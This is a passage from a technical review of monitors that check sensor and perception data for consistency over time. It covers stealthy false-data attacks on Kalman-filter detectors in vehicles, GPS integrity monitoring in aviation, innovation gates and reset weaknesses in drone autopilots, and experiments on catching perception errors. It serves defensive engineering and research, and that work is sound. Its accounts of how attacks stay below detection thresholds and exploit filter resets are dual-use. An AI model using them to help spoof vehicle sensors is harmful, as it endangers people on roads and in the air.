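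Pooling the measurements hardly helps. Over $N$ steps, a constant shift in the innovations adds up in proportion to $N$, and the noise in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. After 26 steps, the total shift is therefore $0.2 \times \sqrt{26}$, or about one standard deviation of the summed noise. The true figure is slightly lower, because the innovation takes almost a second to build up to 0.1 metres. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch the attack about 17% of the time. A test with a false-alarm rate low enough for a road vehicle would almost never catch it.

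A slower attack is even harder to detect. At 0.1 m/s², the false car takes 8.4 seconds to cross the lane, but the total shift over all 84 steps is less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

Lowering $\beta$ would make the innovation larger, but the monitor would then also flag ordinary lane changes, because a car that really changes lanes at 1 m/s² produces the same innovations as the false one. Adding acceleration to the filter's state would improve its tracking of real lane changes, but it would also reduce the innovation in this attack to zero.

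### Grades of stealth

The control literature uses "stealthy" in several senses. According to *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026), most definitions refer to a particular type of detector, and one type may miss an attack that another detects.

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) studies attacks on a monitor that compares the NIS with a threshold. It assumes that the attacker knows the filter and can read and change every sensor value. The attacker can then replace the real innovation with any other.

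In a zero-alarm attack, the substituted innovation always stays below the threshold, so monitoring the alarm rate can reveal the attack. A track tested ten times a second at a 5% false-alarm rate normally averages one flag every two seconds, but produces none during the attack.

In a hidden attack, the monitor raises flags at its normal rate. If that rate is 5% and the monitor only counts flags, one measurement in twenty can exceed the threshold by any amount, so the attacker can use these measurements to push the system arbitrarily far. In simulations by Hashemi and colleagues, the NIS had to reach ten or a hundred times the threshold before the effect became clearly visible. A second, much higher threshold would catch values this large, and Hashemi and colleagues recommend combining detectors.

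*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) defines the strictest grade of stealth. An attack is strictly stealthy if no possible detector can do better than a random guess, meaning that none raises the alarm more often during an attack than in normal operation.

### The best possible detector

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, makes it possible to prove a claim about every detector without listing them all. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of everything the monitor receives in normal operation, and $Q$ the distribution during a particular attack. For any record of measurements, the monitor can compute the ratio of the record's probability under $Q$ to its probability under $P$. According to the lemma, a test that raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold detects at least as many attacks as any other test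 on the same data with the same false-alarm rate, so if this test fails, the others fail too.

The best achievable gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate equals the total variation distance between the two distributions:

$$\max\,(p_{\text{detect}} - p_{\text{false}}) = TV(Q,P) = \frac{1}{2}\int |q(y)-p(y)|\,dy.$$

The distance is zero if the distributions are identical and one if they do not overlap. In the lane example, the attack in effect shifts a bell curve by about one standard deviation, which gives a distance of 0.38. The best possible test would therefore detect about 69% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 31%, and about 2% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the attack's start time and shape are known. For the slower attack, at 0.1 m/s², the distance falls to about 0.07.

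Total variation is hard to calculate for long sequences, so researchers usually bound it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ during an attack. For independent steps, the divergences simply add up. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, call an attack $\epsilon$-stealthy if no detector can ever raise its detection rate more than $\epsilon$ above its false-alarm rate. They show that this holds whenever

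$$KL(Q\,\|\,P) \le \log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.01. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would then catch at most 15% of attacks, however long it ran. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) uses the same definition.

Bai and colleagues use a weaker condition, in which $\epsilon$ limits the KL divergence per step. At 0.01 per step and ten steps a second, the divergence reaches 10 after 100 seconds, which is enough for a good detector to find the attack with very few false alarms. They also identify two signs of an attack: the innovations become correlated in time, or their distribution changes. The detector in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) uses the full distribution of the innovations, so it gets more information from the same data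 than an NIS test does.

### When the false image controls the vehicle

In the lane example, the attacker falsifies another car's position. Khazraei and colleagues consider a more direct attack, in which false images misrepresent the position of the vehicle or machine itself, and its own controller then drives it into danger. They prove that, under certain conditions, such an attack can cause a large deviation while remaining $\epsilon$-stealthy.

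The idea is easiest to follow for a linear system. Let $x_t$ be the true state, $u_t$ the control command and $w_t$ the process noise:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t.$$

The attacker picks a tiny offset $s_0$ and lets it evolve as the system would without control, so that $s_{t+1} = As_t$. At each step the attacker replaces the camera image with the one the camera would record at $x_t - s_t$, and shifts the other sensor readings to match. The controller then sees a false state $e_t = x_t - s_t$. Subtracting the two equations gives

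$$e_{t+1} = Ae_t + Bu_t + w_t.$$

The false state follows the same equation as a real one. The controller keeps it near the target, so the monitor's input looks like that of a system under normal control. But the true state is $e_t + s_t$, and $s_t$ keeps growing if the system is unstable without control.

Suppose that without control any deviation grows by 10% per step, and that the controller halves any deviation it detects. An offset of 0.001 then grows to about 13.8 after 100 steps. In the data that reach the monitor, the attack changes the state by only 0.001 at first, then by 0.0005, 0.00025 and so on. The damage therefore depends on how unstable the system is without control (open-loop instability), while stability under control (closed-loop stability) shrinks the deviation that the monitor could detect. Khazraei and colleagues conclude that a controller that corrects deviations faster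 can make such an attack easier to hide.

For a linear system, the attacker does not need to know the current state. For a nonlinear system, an attacker with an accurate running estimate of the state can come arbitrarily close to strict stealth. An attacker without one can still use the equations of motion, but larger deviations become harder to hide. If the perception network makes large errors, the attacker may lose the guarantee of stealth, but the vehicle also drives worse when there is no attack.

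The theorem does not show that systems that do not meet its conditions are safe. Khazraei and colleagues expect that systems that are stable without control would resist this attack, but leave the formal analysis to later work.

### A pendulum and a car

Khazraei and colleagues tested the attack in two simulations. In the first, a controller trained by reinforcement learning balanced an upside-down pendulum, using camera images and a sensor for angular velocity. A separate network, trained on 500 images, estimated the angle for a monitor based on a Kalman filter and a chi-squared test. The attacker began with offsets of 0.001 in angle and angular velocity and drove the pendulum into the unsafe region. When the estimation error was no more than 0.05, the innovations looked the same as in normal operation. The version of the attack that doesn't use a state estimate also worked.

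The second simulation was of a car keeping its lane at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The controller used the camera image and a heading sensor whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 radians. The attacker started with a heading offset of 0.001 radians and shifted the image sideways to match. The car drifted left or right, depending on the sign of the offset. Khazraei and colleagues set both a chi-squared test and a CUSUM test to a 5% false-alarm rate, and over 1,000 runs neither test raised more alarms during the attack than before it.

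The car drifts slowly because its deviation does not grow exponentially, as a falling pendulum's does. A heading offset of 0.001 radians at 25 metres per second moves it sideways by 2.5 centimetres per second, or 75 centimetres in half a minute. A larger offset would move the car sideways faster but be easier to detect at the start.

The simulations support the argument better than the published check of the theorem's conditions does. The main condition limits how nonlinear the system and the controller may be, relative to how quickly the controller corrects deviations. For the pendulum the limit is 0.057, but the published constants give at least 0.066 for the pendulum's own nonlinearity. For the car, Khazraei and colleagues give a value of 0.0106 against a limit of 0.032, but their constants multiply out to about 0.032. These discrepancies do not contradict the successful attacks, because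 the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. However, the evidence for these two cases comes mainly from simulations with particular detectors rather than from the proof about all detectors.

### How demanding the assumptions are

Khazraei and colleagues deliberately assume a powerful attacker, who knows the system's dynamics and architecture and has enough computing power to plan ahead. The knowledge may be easier to obtain than the computing power. Their attacks don't require the noise statistics, and in the pendulum test the attacker had no access to the perception network. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) finds that for linear systems with Gaussian noise, the attacker generally needs to know only how outputs respond to inputs. An attacker could learn this by studying another vehicle of the same model.

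Getting access is much harder, because the attacker must replace every camera frame without interruption and alter the data from any other sensor that would contradict the images. Khazraei and colleagues acknowledge that physical methods such as shining lasers at a sensor may not achieve this, so the attacker probably has to break into the camera's software or its data connection. They cite cases of people installing custom firmware on Hyundai and Tesla systems as evidence that such access is possible.

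The attacker also needs suitable false images. The theorem proves that they exist but gives no method for making them. In the car simulation, shifting the lane markings by a few pixels was enough. On a real road, nearby objects should shift more than distant ones when the viewpoint moves, so a uniform sideways shift would leave inconsistencies within the image. An attacker with this much access might also have simpler ways to cause a crash.

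The lane attack on a tracked car requires less, because it only has to move one box a few centimetres further in each frame. But it still needs fine control over the detector's output, which a printed patch may not provide.

### Limiting the damage per second

A monitor that cannot detect an attack may still slow it down. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes judging detectors by how much they do so. It assumes an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold and always stays below that threshold. The detection rate is then zero by definition, so the paper compares detectors by how far the attacker can move the system per unit of time, given the same average time between false alarms.

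The formula for the position-only filter gives these limits. To hold the innovation at a value $\nu$, the attacker makes the position drift by $K\nu$ per frame. The table uses the earlier pixel example, with a gain of 0.36, an innovation standard deviation of 5 pixels and 30 frames per second. It assumes the attacker can set the reported position exactly.

| Check | Largest innovation the attacker can hold | Resulting drift |
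|---|---|---|
| Single frame, threshold 3.841 | 9.8 pixels | 106 pixels a second |
| Single frame, threshold 23 | 24 pixels | 259 pixels a second |
| CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 | 2.5 pixels | 27 pixels a second |

The CUSUM limit is so much lower because any innovation that stays above the allowance eventually raises an alarm.

Urbina and colleagues found a similar difference in a room-sized water treatment plant. The attacker reported a tank level that rose more slowly than the real one, and needed a gap of 0.3 metres between the two to make the tank overflow. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. With a test on single measurements, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. With CUSUM, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented any spill.

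A better model of the process also helped. In another part of the plant, an attacker trying to make the water acidic enough to damage the equipment needed more than five minutes against the most detailed model and less than three against two simpler ones. None of the models could prevent the damage indefinitely.

Five minutes may be enough for an operator at a water plant to notice a problem in some other way, but there is much less time in a car. With a velocity filter, the check limits the false position's acceleration instead of its speed, because an attacker who holds the innovation at $\nu$ makes that position accelerate at $\beta\nu/T^2$. In the lane example, a CUSUM allowance of half a standard deviation, or 0.25 metres, permits an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², and the false car crosses the lane in less than two seconds. A physical plausibility check, such as a maximum sideways acceleration,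 would set a similar limit, because real cars can accelerate sideways at least that fast.

*Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) points out that most detectors treat attacks as ordinary anomalies, and proposes designing them to account for the attacker's stealth. This may tighten the limits, but the detector still depends on data the attacker supplies.

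### Evidence outside the attacker's control

A second sensor that the attacker has not compromised provides independent evidence. The innovation contains only the part of the false movement that the filter has not yet absorbed, while a comparison between two sensors contains all of it. Suppose a radar also measures the sideways position of the car ahead, and the difference between radar and camera normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. In the lane example, the sensors disagree by 2 metres after two seconds, which is four standard deviations, while the camera's own innovation is still at a fifth of a standard deviation.

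The results of Bai and colleagues also show the value of untampered sensors. They study an attacker who changes the commands to a linear system but not its measurements. In their setting, a strictly stealthy attack cannot worsen the filter's estimates, and an attacker willing to leave more evidence can do more damage. Urbina and colleagues likewise found it harder to attack actuators without detection than to falsify sensor readings.

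The defender may only need to protect some of the sensors. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) assumes an all-knowing attacker but bases the defender's model on a set of secure sensors whose noise has known bounds. Ensuring that these sensors are independent is difficult, because even a radar and a camera are not independent if they send their data through the same compromised computer.

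Another option is to probe the system actively. In watermarking, the controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands and checks whether the measurements respond to it. This works well against replay attacks, in which the attacker plays back old sensor recordings. The recordings look normal, and Hashemi and colleagues note that ordinary detectors are not enough to counter them.

Suppose the secret signal typically moves the measurement by a fifth of the innovation's standard deviation. The filter's prediction includes the signal's effect, so in normal operation the innovations are uncorrelated with the signal. During a replay, the filter predicts a response that the recording does not contain, so the innovations become correlated with the signal. After 400 steps, or 40 seconds at ten measurements a second, the correlation is about four standard deviations from zero. A stronger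 signal would shorten the detection delay but disturb the ride more.

Watermarking misses the linear attack described by Khazraei and colleagues, because the attacker subtracts an offset from live measurements, which still contain the response to the secret signal. To expose this attack, the defender would have to secretly change how the system evolves, for example from $A$ to $A'$. The false state would then contain an extra term $(A'-A)s_t$, which grows with the attack. Such changes are easier to make in an industrial plant than in a car, whose dynamics depend mostly on its mass, tyres and speed.

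Watermarking is also of limited use for tracking other vehicles, since a car can't send them commands. The car can make small steering movements to change its own viewpoint, and a replayed video would not change in response. But a printed patch on the car ahead would move in the image just as a real object does.

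## How navigation and sensor-fusion engineers use the test

Aircraft have relied on independent evidence to check their GPS positions since the mid-1990s. A GPS receiver measures its distance to each satellite in view and needs four of these distances to find its position and correct its own clock. If more satellites are in view, the receiver can check whether all the distances agree. Engineers call this check receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The idea dates from the late 1980s, according to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, and hundreds of thousands of aircraft have used it. Basic RAIM compares satellites with one another at a single moment, so it is closer to a check across sensors than to a temporal consistency check. Drone autopilots rely much more on the innovation, which is the difference between a sensor's measurement and the value the navigation filter predicted for it.

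### Protection levels in aviation

*Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2012) describes a newer version that combines several satellite systems, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo. It is designed for landing approaches in which satellites guide the aircraft down to 200 feet. If the vertical position error exceeds 35 metres, the system must warn the pilot within six seconds, and the probability that it fails to do so must stay below one in ten million.

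The receiver first computes its position from all satellites. It then leaves out one satellite, or a group that might fail together, and computes the position again. If satellite $k$ is faulty, the position without it is still sound. The receiver raises an alarm if the two positions differ by more than a threshold $T_k$. Engineers derive the threshold from the allowed rate of false alerts, about four per million approaches.

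A smaller fault can shift the position without raising an alarm. The receiver therefore also computes a protection level, which is a distance that the true error should almost never exceed. The error is at most the difference between the two positions plus the error of the position without satellite $k$. If there was no alarm, the first part is below $T_k$. The second part is ordinary noise with standard deviation $\sigma_k$. Leaving aside small constant biases, the probability that fault $k$ occurs and pushes the error past a level $L$ undetected is at most about

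$$p_k\,Q\!\left(\frac{L-T_k}{\sigma_k}\right),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the fault and $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The receiver adds up these terms for all faults, includes one for noise without any fault, and chooses $L$ so that the total meets the budget.

Suppose a satellite fails with probability $10^{-4}$ per approach, its share of the budget is $5 \times 10^{-9}$, the threshold is 10 metres and $\sigma_k$ is 3 metres. $Q$ must be $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which corresponds to 3.9 standard deviations, so the protection level is 10 + 3.9 × 3, or 21.7 metres. This is below 35 metres, so the approach can go ahead. If the satellites are badly placed in the sky and both $T_k$ and $\sigma_k$ double, the protection level rises to about 43 metres. The receiver then reports that it cannot support the approach, even though it has detected no fault.

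After an alarm, the receiver tries to exclude the faulty satellite. An excluded satellite stays out of the solution for at least ten minutes. Blanch and colleagues also include a chi-squared test on all satellites together. If this test fails but none of the individual comparisons does, the fault is probably one the designers did not list. The receiver then withdraws the protection level and does not attempt an exclusion.

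### Testing for one failure in ten million hours

Demonstrating a risk of $10^{-7}$ per hour by direct simulation would take more than 300 million one-hour trials. *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) explains how a draft aviation standard avoids this. The test multiplies the fault probabilities by about 830, so about 380,000 trials are enough. The receiver is allowed to fail about 45 of them, where a failure means the error exceeded the protection level without an alarm. A receiver that exactly meets the requirement would average 32 failures, and one with twice the permitted risk would average 63.

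The simulated faults are deliberately difficult to detect, because the satellite biases cause a large position error with as little disagreement between the satellites as possible. Each fault grows steadily until the position error reaches 1.5 times the protection level, so it passes through every intermediate size, including the one that a given algorithm handles worst.

The tests take the fault rates and durations as given, so they show that the receiver is safe if satellites fail as rarely as the standard assumes. Other evidence has to support those rates.

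### Errors that grow slowly

Navigation engineers have long had trouble with gradual faults. *A Difference Test Method for Early Detection of Slowly Growing Errors* (2007) identifies errors that grow by less than two metres a second as the hardest to detect early. A test that checks each moment separately raises an alarm only once the error reaches the threshold. In the example above, a height error growing by half a metre a second takes about 20 seconds to reach 10 metres. The alarm is late, but the protection level already allows for undetected errors of that size.

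Detection is harder when GPS and inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) feed the same Kalman filter. The filter uses GPS to correct the inertial position, so a slow GPS error also shifts the prediction, as in the lane example. *Improved integrity algorithms for integrated GPS/INS systems* describes a "rate detector" that finds the worst of these errors in 40% less time than existing methods. A slow enough error can still corrupt the position estimate before it is detected.

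A spoofer, someone who transmits false GPS signals, can falsify the signals of all satellites consistently, so comparing them with one another reveals nothing wrong. *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position* instead uses the inertial sensors as the redundant source and tests a history of their disagreements with GPS. False radio signals do not affect the inertial sensors, but the sensors' own position error grows over time, so they are better at exposing a fast false drift than a very slow one.

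### Gates in a drone autopilot

PX4 is open-source autopilot software for drones. Its filter predicts position, velocity and orientation from inertial sensors that report at least 100 times a second. It then compares the prediction with measurements from GPS, a barometer, a magnetometer and, on some drones, a range finder or cameras.

Each type of measurement has its own gate. The defaults in PX4's *Parameter Reference* are 5 standard deviations for GPS position and barometric height, 3 for the magnetometer and 2.6 for magnetic heading. With Gaussian noise, the GPS gate would reject one good reading in 1.7 million, or about one every two days at ten readings a second. The heading gate would reject about one in 107. These rates are acceptable because the drone loses only one reading with each false rejection.

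ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, requires more evidence for an emergency response than for rejecting a measurement. It expresses the size of each innovation as a fraction of its limit. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes values below 0.3 as typical of good sensor data, and the filter rejects anything above 1. According to *EKF Failsafe*, the emergency response starts when at least two of the values for compass, position and velocity exceed a set level for one second. In autonomous flight, the drone then lands by default, and the pilot can still steer it.

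In one recorded incident, interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted the GPS data. The position and velocity values both rose above the threshold of 0.8, and the drone soon switched to landing. With a higher threshold, it would have flown further off course before switching. A threshold as low as 0.6 triggers the switch sooner but may make a healthy drone land during an aggressive manoeuvre.

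PX4 can also switch between sensors. With two inertial units and two magnetometers, it can run four filters, one for each combination, and use the one with the most consistent data. This protects against a sensor that sticks or suddenly develops a bias. In the default setup with one filter, PX4 switches sensors before the data reach the filter, which protects against lost data but not wrong data.

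PX4 applies a temporal consistency check in the strict sense to some range finders. The check compares how fast the measured distance to the ground changes with the drone's estimated vertical speed. If they disagree, for example because a payload blocks the view, PX4 ignores the range finder for the rest of the flight unless it later passes the test for at least one second while the drone climbs or descends at half a metre a second or more. Requiring movement prevents a stuck reading from passing while the drone hovers.

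### When a filter rejects correct measurements

A gate relies on the prediction being roughly right. If the prediction is wrong, the gate can reject the measurements that would correct it, which engineers call lock-out. Suppose GPS drops out on a drone whose accelerometer has an unnoticed constant error of 0.12 m/s². GPS noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 metres, and the gate is set at 5 standard deviations.

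1. The filter continues on the inertial sensors alone. After ten seconds, its position is wrong by ½ × 0.12 × 10², or 6 metres.
2. The filter treats accelerometer errors as random noise that partly cancels out, so it underestimates its own error. Say its stated uncertainty is 0.6 metres.
3. GPS returns with a correct position. The innovation is 6 metres, but its expected standard deviation is only √(0.6² + 0.8²), or 1 metre. The gate therefore rejects the reading.
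4. Without a correction, the error keeps growing. After 20 seconds it is 24 metres, while the gate has widened to only 9.4 metres.

After an outage of eight seconds, the filter would still have accepted GPS, because the error was 3.8 metres and the gate was 4.5 metres. If the outage lasts longer than about nine seconds, the filter never recovers by itself, because the error from a constant bias grows in proportion to $t^2$, faster than the uncertainty from random acceleration noise, which grows in proportion to $t^{1.5}$. PX4 reduces the problem by estimating the accelerometer's bias, though an overconfident estimate would cause a similar problem. ArduPilot's *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection* puts the useful life of a position estimate without GPS at about ten seconds.

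In *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, a thread on the PX4 forum, a user describes the same sequence. An unofficial reply explains that the filter's uncertainty grows after repeated rejections, which widens the gate until valid GPS data fit again. The example shows that the gate may not widen fast enough. In another thread, *Things after EKF2 innovations fail*, a user reports that a drone flew away after its filter rejected GPS data whose own quality figures looked normal. This is consistent with a lock-out, but a wrongly set sensor delay could also explain the rejections.

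Even a good filter can reject a healthy sensor if the filter's model of the world is wrong. PX4's documentation gives the example of a drone that flies up a slope at a constant height above the ground. The range finder measures no change while the accelerometers measure a climb, so a filter that assumes flat ground rejects the range finder. PX4's response to the same innovations then depends on whether other height sources are active. If there are none, it resets the height estimate to match the range finder after five seconds. If there are others, it declares the range finder faulty.

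### Resets and the openings they create

Engineers use a timeout to end a lock-out, in which the filter keeps rejecting readings. PX4's *estimator::parameters Struct Reference*, which documents an older version of the code, lists a limit of seven seconds of inertial navigation before the filter tries to reset its position to the measurements. ArduPilot also resets to GPS after about seven seconds of rejected readings.

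But because of the timeout, the filter adopts a false GPS position once it has lasted seven seconds. The innovation then drops to almost zero, and the false position passes the check. In *EKF3*, a thread on the ArduPilot forum, a user describes a drone that navigated steadily by camera during a GPS outage. When GPS came back with a position about 300 metres off, the filter appeared to jump to it. The user was sending the camera data in a GPS-like format, which may have contributed.

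PX4 offers two settings for this problem. Automatic mode, the default, assumes GPS is generally reliable. The alternative avoids a reset as long as another sensor can supply position or velocity. PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)* describes this setting as experimental. The table shows what happens when an operator switches on GPS mid-flight.

| GPS data | Automatic mode | Dead-reckoning mode |
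|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The drone adopts the false position | The filter rejects GPS as faulty |
| Correct | The drone adopts the correct position | The filter accepts GPS if its own estimate is close enough, and otherwise rejects it as faulty |

Automatic mode fails when GPS is wrong, and dead-reckoning mode fails when the filter itself has drifted. Engineers cannot tell these cases apart from the innovation alone, because it measures only the gap between the GPS position and the filter's estimate. Neither mode can automatically detect a GPS position that is already wrong when the drone starts, because there is no earlier estimate to compare it with.

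Instead of rejecting a reading with a large innovation, ArduPilot can clip the innovation to the size of the gate, which limits each reading's effect. Clipping prevents a permanent lock-out because correct readings keep pulling the estimate back, but false readings also keep pulling it away. With a gain of 0.05, a gate of 3 metres and five readings a second, a persistent false position moves the estimate of a simple position-only filter by 0.75 metres a second. ArduPilot recommends tighter gates with this option.

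### Responses to an alarm in cars

Radar and camera trackers in cars can have much tighter gates than PX4. The tracker by Wojke and colleagues, for example, rejects 5% of genuine matches. Lock-out is usually short, because unmatched tracks soon expire and the rejected detections can start a new track. This works like a reset and has a similar weakness, because a false object that persists for long enough becomes an established track, even if it contradicts the old one.

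Abdo, Malek and colleagues (2024), in *AVMON*, present a detector for attacks on car and drone sensors. They point out that an inaccurate prediction forces the designer to loosen the threshold, which lets an attacker do more without being detected. They therefore tune the filter to the vehicle and train a neural network to predict the filter's remaining error. They don't study how to respond to an alarm, because that is difficult and depends on the situation.

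In aviation, one response is to hand control to a simpler component that engineers already trust. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an uncertified jet engine controller. A monitor watches critical engine parameters, and a fallback regulates the fuel flow if they approach an unsafe state. The fallback works without a diagnosis of the controller's fault. A fallback for a car's perception system is harder to design, because a simpler component may not be able to locate pedestrians either.

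Castelino and colleagues propose that vehicles and roadside sensors with overlapping views send one another lists of the objects they detect. A monitor would combine the lists and check for objects that one vehicle has missed or falsely detected. This would provide more independent evidence than one car's camera can, but it is still a concept, and they suggest testing it first in a simulator. They also note that a monitor outside the vehicle may have difficulty responding in real time.

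Car-industry standards also cover monitoring. ISO 21448 calls for manufacturers to watch for newly discovered hazards once vehicles are on the road. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, covers measures during operation. Fleet monitoring can show over weeks or months that a detector often misses a certain kind of object, but a runtime monitor has to raise its alarm before a particular collision. According to Castelino and colleagues, the autonomous-vehicle safety standard UL 4600 recommends runtime monitoring for faults and violations of design assumptions.

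### What a neural detector lacks

Aviation engineers can state a probability of missed detection because they can supply every term in the formula for the protection level. For a neural detector, most of these terms are missing or uncertain.

The first is the fault probability $p_k$. In Advanced RAIM, a ground system sends receivers regular updates on how often satellites fail. The *ARAIM milestone 2 report* notes that new satellite systems may have higher fault rates at first. A neural detector's error rate also depends on driving conditions and can change with any software update.

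An unknown fault rate would be manageable by itself. If the designer in the earlier example assumed that satellite $k$ was always faulty, the required margin would rise from 3.9 to 5.7 standard deviations, and the protection level from 21.7 to 27.2 metres.

Simultaneous faults are a bigger problem. If each of 20 satellites fails independently with probability $10^{-4}$ per approach, the probability of three or more failures is about 1.1 in a billion. The receiver can therefore limit its checks to faults in one satellite, two satellites, or a whole satellite system. A designer cannot assume that 20 camera frames fail independently, because a network's errors tend to persist from frame to frame. Comparing the camera with a second type of sensor can reveal a disagreement, but the designer needs a third type to tell which sensor is wrong.

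The formula also needs a bound on ordinary errors, $\sigma_k$. *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025) reports that satellite orbit and clock errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Engineers bound these tails with a wider Gaussian, which enlarges the protection level and makes some aircraft approaches unavailable.

For a neural detector, this precaution could increase the protection level much more. With the Student's t distribution that Dalevi and Sjöberg used for a driving perception system, the margin in the example rises from 3.9 to 11 standard deviations. Even with the same threshold, the protection level becomes 43 metres, above the 35-metre limit. If the detector misses an object completely, there is no measurement, so $\sigma_k$ has no error to describe.

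## Experiments with ordinary perception errors

Ordinary perception errors are those that no attacker caused. For example, a detector may lose a car for one frame, or miss a stationary truck in every frame until the vehicle hits it. A check over time has a good chance of catching the one-frame gap because it is inconsistent with the frames before and after, but a miss that lasts from the first frame onwards creates no inconsistency in the detector's own history.

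A monitor's recall is the share of perception errors that trigger an alarm, and its precision is the share of alarms that point to an actual error. Several studies report only one of the two, or measure recall on artificial errors.

### Rules against flickering boxes

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turn developers' knowledge of typical mistakes into checks called model assertions, each at most 60 lines of code. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score, where zero means the function found no problem.

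The experiments tested several assertions on a vehicle detector that was trained on still images and run on night-time street video. Another assertion compared a camera with a laser scanner (lidar) on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. For each assertion, 50 alarms were picked at random and checked by hand to see whether the detector had made an error.

| Assertion | Triggers when | Precision |
|---|---|---|
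| flicker, appear | an object vanishes or shows up for less than a set time | 96%, 88% |
| multibox | three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| agree | a lidar box has no matching camera box, or the reverse | 98% |

In the remaining flicker and appear alarms, the detector was right, but the program that matches boxes between frames made a mistake. With only 50 alarms checked, an observed precision of 88% is consistent with a true precision from about 76% to 95%.

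The assertions also found errors that a confidence check would miss. Some of the wrong boxes had higher confidence scores than 90% of all boxes in the video.

The precision figures do not measure how many errors the assertions missed. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how often an unflagged frame contains an error. The detector scored only 34.4 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, so many unflagged frames may have contained errors too. A separate test on television news used 50 hour-long segments already known to be problematic.

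The flicker assertion also detects errors late. When a car's box disappears, the car may really have left the picture. The gap becomes suspicious only when the box returns, and by then the detector has found the car again. The assertion is therefore better suited to collecting training data than to warning a vehicle during the gap. Kang and colleagues used it this way, with a program that filled in missing boxes from neighbouring frames. They retrained the detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the assertion. The accuracy score rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any human labelling, which suggests that most of the corrections were right.

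The check also needs a high enough frame rate. nuScenes has labels for only two frames a second, which Kang and colleagues considered too slow for detecting flicker.

### Errors injected into recorded tracks

Dalevi and Sjöberg applied a similar rule to driving recordings, mostly from highways. The rule caught every object that vanished for one time step and then returned. They counted all of these as errors, although some of the objects may have passed behind another vehicle. A second rule, which checked for sudden changes of class, caught 91% of injected changes for pedestrians, 97% for trucks and 99% for cars.

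Most of their tests concerned motion. They altered the reported position or velocity of 100 recorded cars and looked for the alterations with a measure modelled on the NIS:

$$\Psi = e^\top R^{-1} e.$$

Here $e$ is the difference between a measurement and a smoothed estimate, and $R$ is the covariance of the measurement noise. The smoothed estimate also uses later measurements from the same window of one to five seconds, which makes it more accurate than a filter's prediction but delays the alarm.

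The table shows recall for cars with a five-second window. One method is a Kalman filter with smoothing, which assumes constant velocity. The other combines a factor graph, which estimates all states in the window together, with a motion model that allows turns. "Moderate" errors are of a size that occurs fairly often in the real data, and "severe" ones are rarer.

| Injected error | Kalman, moderate | Kalman, severe | Factor graph, moderate | Factor graph, severe |
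|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity bias | 40% | 100% | 33% | 99% |
| One-step velocity spike | 5% | 87% | 42% | 100% |
| One-step position spike | 10% | 98% | 35% | 100% |
| Velocity drift | 38% | 77% | 22% | 73% |
| Position drift | 29% | 96% | 32% | 96% |

Both methods detected most of the severe errors but missed most of the moderate ones. Among the severe errors, a slow drift in velocity was the hardest to detect. The factor graph was much better at detecting moderate spikes but no better at detecting drift.

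To measure precision, Dalevi and Sjöberg ran the methods on unaltered recordings and checked the flagged cars by hand. About 80% of the flagged cars had a real inconsistency. In many of the false alarms, position and velocity were consistent with each other and looked reasonable, but the motion model was too rigid to follow the car.

Even so, the methods would raise far too many flags for a driver. For cars, the threshold was the 99.25th percentile of the tuning scores, so twenty tracks at 10 Hz would produce about 1.5 flags a second. For pedestrians, whom the perception system tracked less reliably, the threshold was the 90th percentile, which would produce 20 flags a second.

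A simpler check, temporal coherence, compares the overlap between successive boxes with the overlap that the reported velocity implies. It caught 92% of the moderate errors for cars, but its precision was only 28% for cars and 15% for trucks. Its recall for cars fell slightly when the errors became larger, which suggests that many of its flags had little to do with the injected errors.

Every motion error in these tests changed only the position or only the velocity. A velocity that is wrong throughout a track still contradicts the changes in position, so the methods could detect a constant bias. The tests did not include errors in which the wrong position and wrong velocity agree, as they would if a network misjudged a car's distance by a steadily growing amount and reported a matching velocity.

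### A learned model of normal tracks

*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written motion model with a neural network that learns what normal tracks look like. The monitor is meant for vehicles already on the road. It flags unusual tracks for the manufacturer to analyse later and does not intervene in the driving.

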